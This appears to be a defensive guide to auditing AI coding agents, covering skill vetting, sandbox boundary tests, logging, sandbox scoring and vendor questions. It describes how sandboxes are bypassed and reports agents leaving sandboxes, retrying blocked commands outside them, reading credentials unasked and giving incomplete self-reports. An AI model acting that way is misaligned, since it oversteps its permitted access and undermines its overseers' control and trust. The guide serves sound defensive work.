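Requiring both checks to agree removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed attacks. This rule would suit automatic blocking, where each false alarm blocks a harmless skill. Accepting an alert from either check would suit a company that installs few skills and can investigate every warning.

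The benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. A second model that reads the same text with similar instructions may misclassify the same skill. But two scanners that look for entirely different problems should not have to agree. Of the 206 ClawHub skills judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14, so requiring both flags would have caught at most 14. It is better to follow up each alert with a check suited to it, such as running a suspicious script in isolation.

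Benchmarks can hide this problem because a much larger share of their skills are malicious than in registries. In the SkillGate test, 9.1% of the skills were malicious and 87.5% of the alerts were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of skills were malicious, about 41% of the alerts would be correct. Tencent's published rates imply that about 70% of its test cases were bad skills, so the share of correct alerts in that test is an even poorer guide to the share in a real registry.

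### Admitting a new component

The following procedure puts the cheapest checks first. A team can stop as soon as it finds a reason to reject the component.

1. Decide whether the team needs the component at all, and which files, credentials and destinations its task requires.
2. Record the publisher, source, exact version and hash, along with every other component that it brings in.
3. Read the skill text, tool descriptions and hooks. Follow any links, and reject a component that fetches new instructions from a source the team does not trust.
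4. Scan the files with a code scanner and with a tool that reads instructions. Investigate each alert instead of counting how many tools agree.
5. Run the component in a disposable virtual machine with fake credentials, and give it the kind of task it is meant for. Compare the files it opens and the addresses it contacts with the list from the first step.
6. Install the reviewed version with only the permissions on that list, pin it and add it to the inventory. Repeat the checks when its version, text or permissions change.

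A short skill without scripts or links may take only a few minutes to review. With a remote tool server, the team has to decide whether it trusts the operator, and should connect the server only in sessions that can access only data the team is willing to send there.

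## Checking the running platform and its vendor

A team can review every component and still not know what the installed platform can do. The sandbox may be off, an old allowlist entry may override it, or a tool server may run outside it. Rather than relying on the platform's settings, a boundary audit tests what it can reach and change by attempting harmless actions that a working boundary should stop.

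### An example team

Suppose ten developers use a coding agent on their Macs with its sandbox turned on. The sandbox lets shell commands change only the project and temporary folders and contact only listed websites. If a command fails there, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox.

The agent has three tool servers. One runs on each laptop and queries a test database, and two remote ones search documentation and manage the company's issue tracker. All ten laptops hold the same cloud token in an environment variable. The token can change both the company's test systems and its live service.

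Each developer also has a personal allowlist, so the team may have ten different boundaries. According to @IT, Docker advises writing down what an agent may reach in a form that others can review, instead of relying on lists on individual laptops. The team should do this first so that it can compare the audit results with the written rules.

### Five tests

The tests should measure the platform, not the model's willingness to cooperate. The simplest way to do this is to write a short test script and openly ask the agent to run it. If the model refuses, the result is inconclusive, not a pass. The team should repeat each test through the agent's file tools and tool servers, because the sandbox may cover only shell commands.

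Every test also needs a control, in which a developer first runs the script by hand, outside the agent, to confirm that it works. Otherwise a test server that was down would look like a successful block.

| What to find out | Harmless test | Pass | Change on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent can write | It tries to create an empty marker file in the project, the home folder and its own settings folder | Only the marker in the project appears | Narrow the writable folders, and confine any tool that ignored them |
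| Which outside programs act on those files | It writes a project setting whose only effect would be to create a marker outside the project, and a developer reopens the project | No outside marker appears unless the developer approves a prompt showing the command | Turn off the automatic feature, or give the agent a separate copy of the project |
| Which local services it can contact | It tries to reach a test service on the laptop and asks Docker for its version number | Both attempts fail | Block local connections, or give the agent its own Docker service in a virtual machine |
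| Which credentials it can use | The team swaps the cloud token for a dummy, and the script reports whether it can see the dummy | It cannot | Move the real token to a proxy outside the sandbox and reduce its permissions |
| Where it can send data | It sends a random marker to an unlisted server that the team owns, by web request and by name lookup | The marker does not appear in the server's logs or those of the team's name server | Close the route that let it through |

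**Files.** In the example, shell commands pass the first test. But when the agent uses the local database server to export a result, the server saves the marker in the home folder, because it runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. The team can run this server in a container that can access only an export folder, then repeat the test.

The second test needs a separate run for each program that reads the project, such as the editor, its Git and Python extensions, and the build tools. Suppose the editor creates the outside marker as soon as the developer reopens the project, so the team turns off automatic tasks. The team still has to test the Git extension.

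This test is still needed when the agent runs in a virtual machine. @IT reports that Docker Sandboxes shares the live project folder by default, so an agent can still change Git hooks and build scripts that later run on the host. A changed hook does not appear in Git's list of changes. Several sandboxes can also read and write a shared store of skills. The team can test this by adding a harmless line to a test skill from one sandbox and checking whether a second sandbox loads it.

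**Local services.** To test whether the agent can contact Docker, the team can have it request Docker's version number, which doesn't start a container. In the example, Docker responds. The team can block the connection if the agent doesn't need containers. If it does, one option is an arrangement that Docker sells. According to Docker, each sandbox gets a private Docker service where the host's containers aren't visible. The team can check this during the same test by comparing the containers visible to the agent with those visible to the host.

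**Credentials.** The agent can see the dummy token, so the example fails the fourth test. Agents can also pick up credentials without an attack. In an example from Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a user asks an agent to set up a GitHub login, and the agent reads a file of stored passwords to save the user a step. Akhond and colleagues used dummy secrets to reconstruct a similar case, in which a user asks OpenClaw to debug a project and the agent reads configuration files that contain keys.

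The team should therefore also put a dummy credential in a configuration file, give the agent an ordinary debugging task, and search the session record for its value. With a hosted model, any secret the agent reads will normally leave the laptop in the next prompt.

Moving the token to a proxy prevents the agent from copying it but not from using it. To test the token's permissions, the team can place an empty file in the live service's storage and have the agent try to overwrite it. The cloud provider should reject the write. In the example the write succeeds, so the team replaces the shared token with a short-lived one for each session, limited to the test systems. If a session's token leaks, the team can revoke it without interrupting the other nine developers.

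**Destinations.** The sandbox blocks the marker at first. But the command that sends it is on one developer's allowlist, so the agent retries the command outside the sandbox and the marker arrives. The team turns off such retries.

Even after this change, data can leave through approved routes. The team can have the agent write a marker into a test issue, then check who can read it. If outsiders can, the agent should have read-only access to the tracker for most tasks. The documentation server also receives the agent's searches, and its operator may keep them.

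The team should rerun the script whenever there is an update, a tool server is added or settings change. It should not treat written instructions to the model as boundaries. Anthropic reports that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task.

### What logs must record

Suppose someone finds that a storage setting in the live service changed overnight. With the original setup, the cloud provider's log shows only that the change was made with the shared token. Any of the ten developers or their agents could have made it, as could a thief with a copy of the token.

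*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries, describes a similar problem in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs at least the following, linked by a session number and the developer's name:

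| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component versions | The platform, model, tool servers and skills in use, with hashes where possible | Whether a faulty or altered version was running |
| Prompting text | The messages, files and tool results the model received before the action, with their sources | Whether the instruction could have come from an outsider |
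| Approval | The person, rule or classifier that allowed the action, and the prompt a person saw | Whether someone made a mistake or a rule was too loose |
| Command | The full command, its folder and environment, and the credential it used | What the command could do at that moment |
| Later effects | Changed files, programs that then read or ran them, network connections and changes in the cloud | Whether harm followed after the command had ended |

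With these records, the investigator could trace the storage change to a session, then to a command approved through an allowlist entry, and then to an issue that the agent had read just before. This would not prove that the issue caused the action, because the log records what text the model received but not which sentence influenced it.

Platforms are most likely to miss the later effects of an agent's actions. In a trust handoff, the agent's record ends when it writes a file, but the editor may run that file hours later. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording which program outside the sandbox read the file and what it then ran. Pillar sells a product that does this, but operating-system logs of files and processes can provide some of the same information.

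A team should not rely only on the agent for a record of what it did. An article in Superuser makes this point under the heading "You Can't Trust What the Agent Reports About Itself". A model's summary may leave out a step, and a command run outside the sandbox may be able to edit a log on the laptop. The team should copy the runtime's records to another machine as the agent works and compare them with the cloud provider's logs.

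Full prompts may contain source code, personal data and credentials, so the log needs protection. The team can remove known secrets before storing the prompts and limit who can read the rest.

A simple check is to run the five tests again and give only the logs to a colleague who was not involved. The logs are adequate if the colleague can work out what the agent tried, who or what approved it, and which attempts succeeded.

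### Scoring the sandbox

The tests produce a list of passes and failures, which is hard to compare between products. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* offers a common scale. Its author published it in March 2026 and has scored 26 products with it so far. The taxonomy divides protection into seven layers and rates how strongly a sandbox enforces each one:

- 0 means no enforcement.
- 1 means that the program in the sandbox can ignore or get around the limit.
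- 2 means that separate software enforces the limit and the program cannot bypass it, although an operator can change it.
- 3 means that the operating system's kernel enforces the limit and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to protect is absent from the sandbox, as when a sandbox has no network device.

A dash means that the product does not address the layer. The taxonomy also has a separate scale for how precise each control is.

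The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, adds stricter rules. Any way to opt out of a limit reduces its score to 1. Human approval earns no points, because the person provides the protection and not the sandbox. Applying these rules to shell commands in the example gives the following scores:

| Layer | Before the audit | After | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute isolation | 1 | 3 | The kernel enforced the limits, but the agent could retry commands outside them |
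| Resource limits | – | – | Nothing caps memory or processor use |
| Files | 1 | 3 | The team ended the retries and blocked folders that hold credentials |
| Network | 1 | 2 | The team ended the retries, and a proxy it can reconfigure checks each destination |
| Credentials | 0 | 4 | The token is now in a proxy outside the sandbox |
| Control of actions | 1 | 1 | The platform still judges commands by their names |
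| Logs | 1 | 2 | The team had only session records and now logs each command |

The guide uses these scores to assess seven threats. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Before the audit, the example gets no credit for protecting against any of the seven. Afterwards, it addresses data theft, supply-chain compromise and movement to other systems, and partly addresses the other four.

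The scores show that the biggest improvement came from moving the token and that resource limits are still missing. But "addressed" overstates the protection against data theft, since the agent can still copy source code into the issue tracker. The scale also handles trust handoffs poorly, because a sandbox earns 3 for files if the kernel controls where the agent writes, even if an editor outside the sandbox then runs what the agent wrote.

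The taxonomy's rule for combining products is to take the highest score at each layer, which makes sense if the products confine the same program. In the example, however, the database server runs in its own container, which scores only 2 for compute isolation. An attacker who can choose between the shell and the database server will prefer the one with weaker isolation, so the team should score each separately.

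Published scores may also be for a different configuration from the one a team runs. Claude Code scores 3 for compute isolation, files and network, although its sandbox is off by default. Under the guide, reviewers score what a product can do once configured and note the weaker default separately.

The project provides a program that tests all seven layers from inside a sandbox without deleting anything or recording credential values. It cannot detect monitoring on the host, may not detect some virtual machines, and does not assess resource limits on macOS. Users who follow the guide's instructions download the newest release without checking a hash, so a team should pin and review the program like any other component.

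Nearly all the scores published so far are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder. He also tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but mostly could not, because OpenAI had called it "highly isolated" without naming the isolation mechanism and had not described its file or resource limits.

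He points out that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, and that it scores whether logs exist but not how quickly anyone notices a problem. The example team can measure both by having a colleague use a dummy token without warning the others, then timing how long it takes to notice, stop the agent and revoke the token.

### What OWASP and governments ask for

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, lists risks and links them to incidents, such as tool misuse to the Amazon Q compromise (OWASP, 2025). Other entries cover goal hijacking, identity and privilege abuse, the agentic supply chain and unexpected code execution. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* includes pinning, signed manifests and a way to shut off compromised components among the recommended protections for the supply chain.

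A list like this can help find gaps in an audit. For example, the five tests above do not cover memory poisoning, in which planted text changes an agent's behaviour long afterwards. The team could add a sixth test for this. A developer would have the agent read a harmless false statement in a project file, then check whether the statement appears in the agent's notes at the start of the next session.

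OWASP has also begun to address how platforms enforce rules. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had been given the Agent Control Standard. The standard defines points where outside software can inspect and control an agent platform's actions, so that a company can apply the same policy to several platforms. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* says that agents must be "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable". If vendors adopt the standard, the logs described above should become easier to collect.

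The joint government guidance of May 2026 is more cautious. The six agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The example's original token breaks the first rule. Read strictly, the second could also rule out coding agents that work on confidential source code, although many companies already allow them.

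TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes the guidance as "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This gives the example team a reason to limit the agent to test systems that the team can rebuild. The guidance also warns about platforms that check permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit a decision that is no longer valid.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a shorter list that includes minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring, logging and validation of third-party tools. Users give each other similar advice. Akhond and colleagues grouped 543 suggestions from Reddit discussions of OpenClaw into seven strategies, including minimal permissions, isolation, monitoring and human approval. People seem to agree on which protections matter, but it is harder to find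 out whether an installation has them.

None of these lists measures that. A company can say it limits permissions and keeps logs without showing that a marker file stays inside the project or that an investigator could use the logs. The lists also don't measure how often an attack succeeds against a given platform or how quickly a team stops one. This is partly unavoidable, because general guidance has to apply to very different products.

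The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature and call for evaluations designed for agents. The US standards agency NIST has started an initiative on agent standards, and Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* describes a growing federal focus on interoperability, identity and security controls. Until this work produces an agreed test, a company's own boundary audit is better evidence about its installation than a completed checklist.

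### Questions for the vendor

The audit covers one version of the platform on one day. A buyer also needs to know how the vendor will respond when someone finds a flaw.

| Question | A useful answer | What an outsider can verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which boundaries does the vendor promise to enforce? | A list of security boundaries, and of features that are only conveniences | The published promise, and by testing, whether the product keeps it |
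| Which vulnerabilities has it fixed? | Advisories with affected and fixed versions, including flaws without a CVE | Published records, but not flaws the vendor fixed silently |
| How long do fixes take? | Report and release dates for all serious flaws in the past year | Only cases in which the finder or vendor published both dates |
| How do updates arrive? | Whether they are automatic and signed, and whether a company can require or delay a version | Nearly all of it, on a test computer |
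| How long will the vendor support the product? | An end date, and the versions that receive security fixes | The published date, but not whether the vendor will keep to it |
| Where can people report a flaw? | A monitored address, a disclosure policy and a response time | The address and policy, and past responses that researchers have described |

The vendor's answer about boundaries affects how to interpret its other answers. A buyer should not rely on a feature that the vendor does not promise to enforce, such as Cursor's command allowlist. A vendor may promise to enforce a sandbox but leave it off by default, so the buyer should ask for the exact settings under which the promise applies and run the audit with them.

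Cohen and colleagues suggest more technical questions about which files the agent can write, which programs trust those files, which local services the agent can reach and which commands skip approval. A buyer can check most of the answers with the tests above and compare the results with outside reports in Agent Safehouse's *Agent Investigations*, which cover the file access and network behaviour of agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Agent Safehouse makes a tool for confining these agents, and its reports also describe how that tool limits them.

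A buyer can compare the vendor's list of advisories with its release notes and with researchers' accounts. A flaw that appears only in a researcher's account suggests that the vendor does not always warn users.

One fast fix is weak evidence that a vendor usually fixes flaws quickly. Cursor fixed the flaw in its browser within weeks, but according to @IT, it took about five months to fix the environment-variable flaw, which Pillar reported in August 2025. A vendor that wants to be judged fairly should give the dates for all its serious flaws, including those it has not yet fixed.

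A buyer can check the update mechanism by installing an older version on a test computer and watching whether, when and from where the update arrives. The buyer should also ask the vendor about changes that don't alter the version number, such as a new model or classifier on the vendor's servers. Outsiders may notice a change in behaviour but usually cannot confirm its cause.

The support period matters because vendors replace agent products quickly, as Google did with Gemini CLI. A buyer should ask how much notice the vendor gives before ending support and whether security fixes continue until then.

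A failed audit test is a good reason to use the reporting contact. If the sandbox blocks unlisted destinations according to the documentation, but the team's server still receives the marker, the team can send the vendor the version, settings and harmless script.
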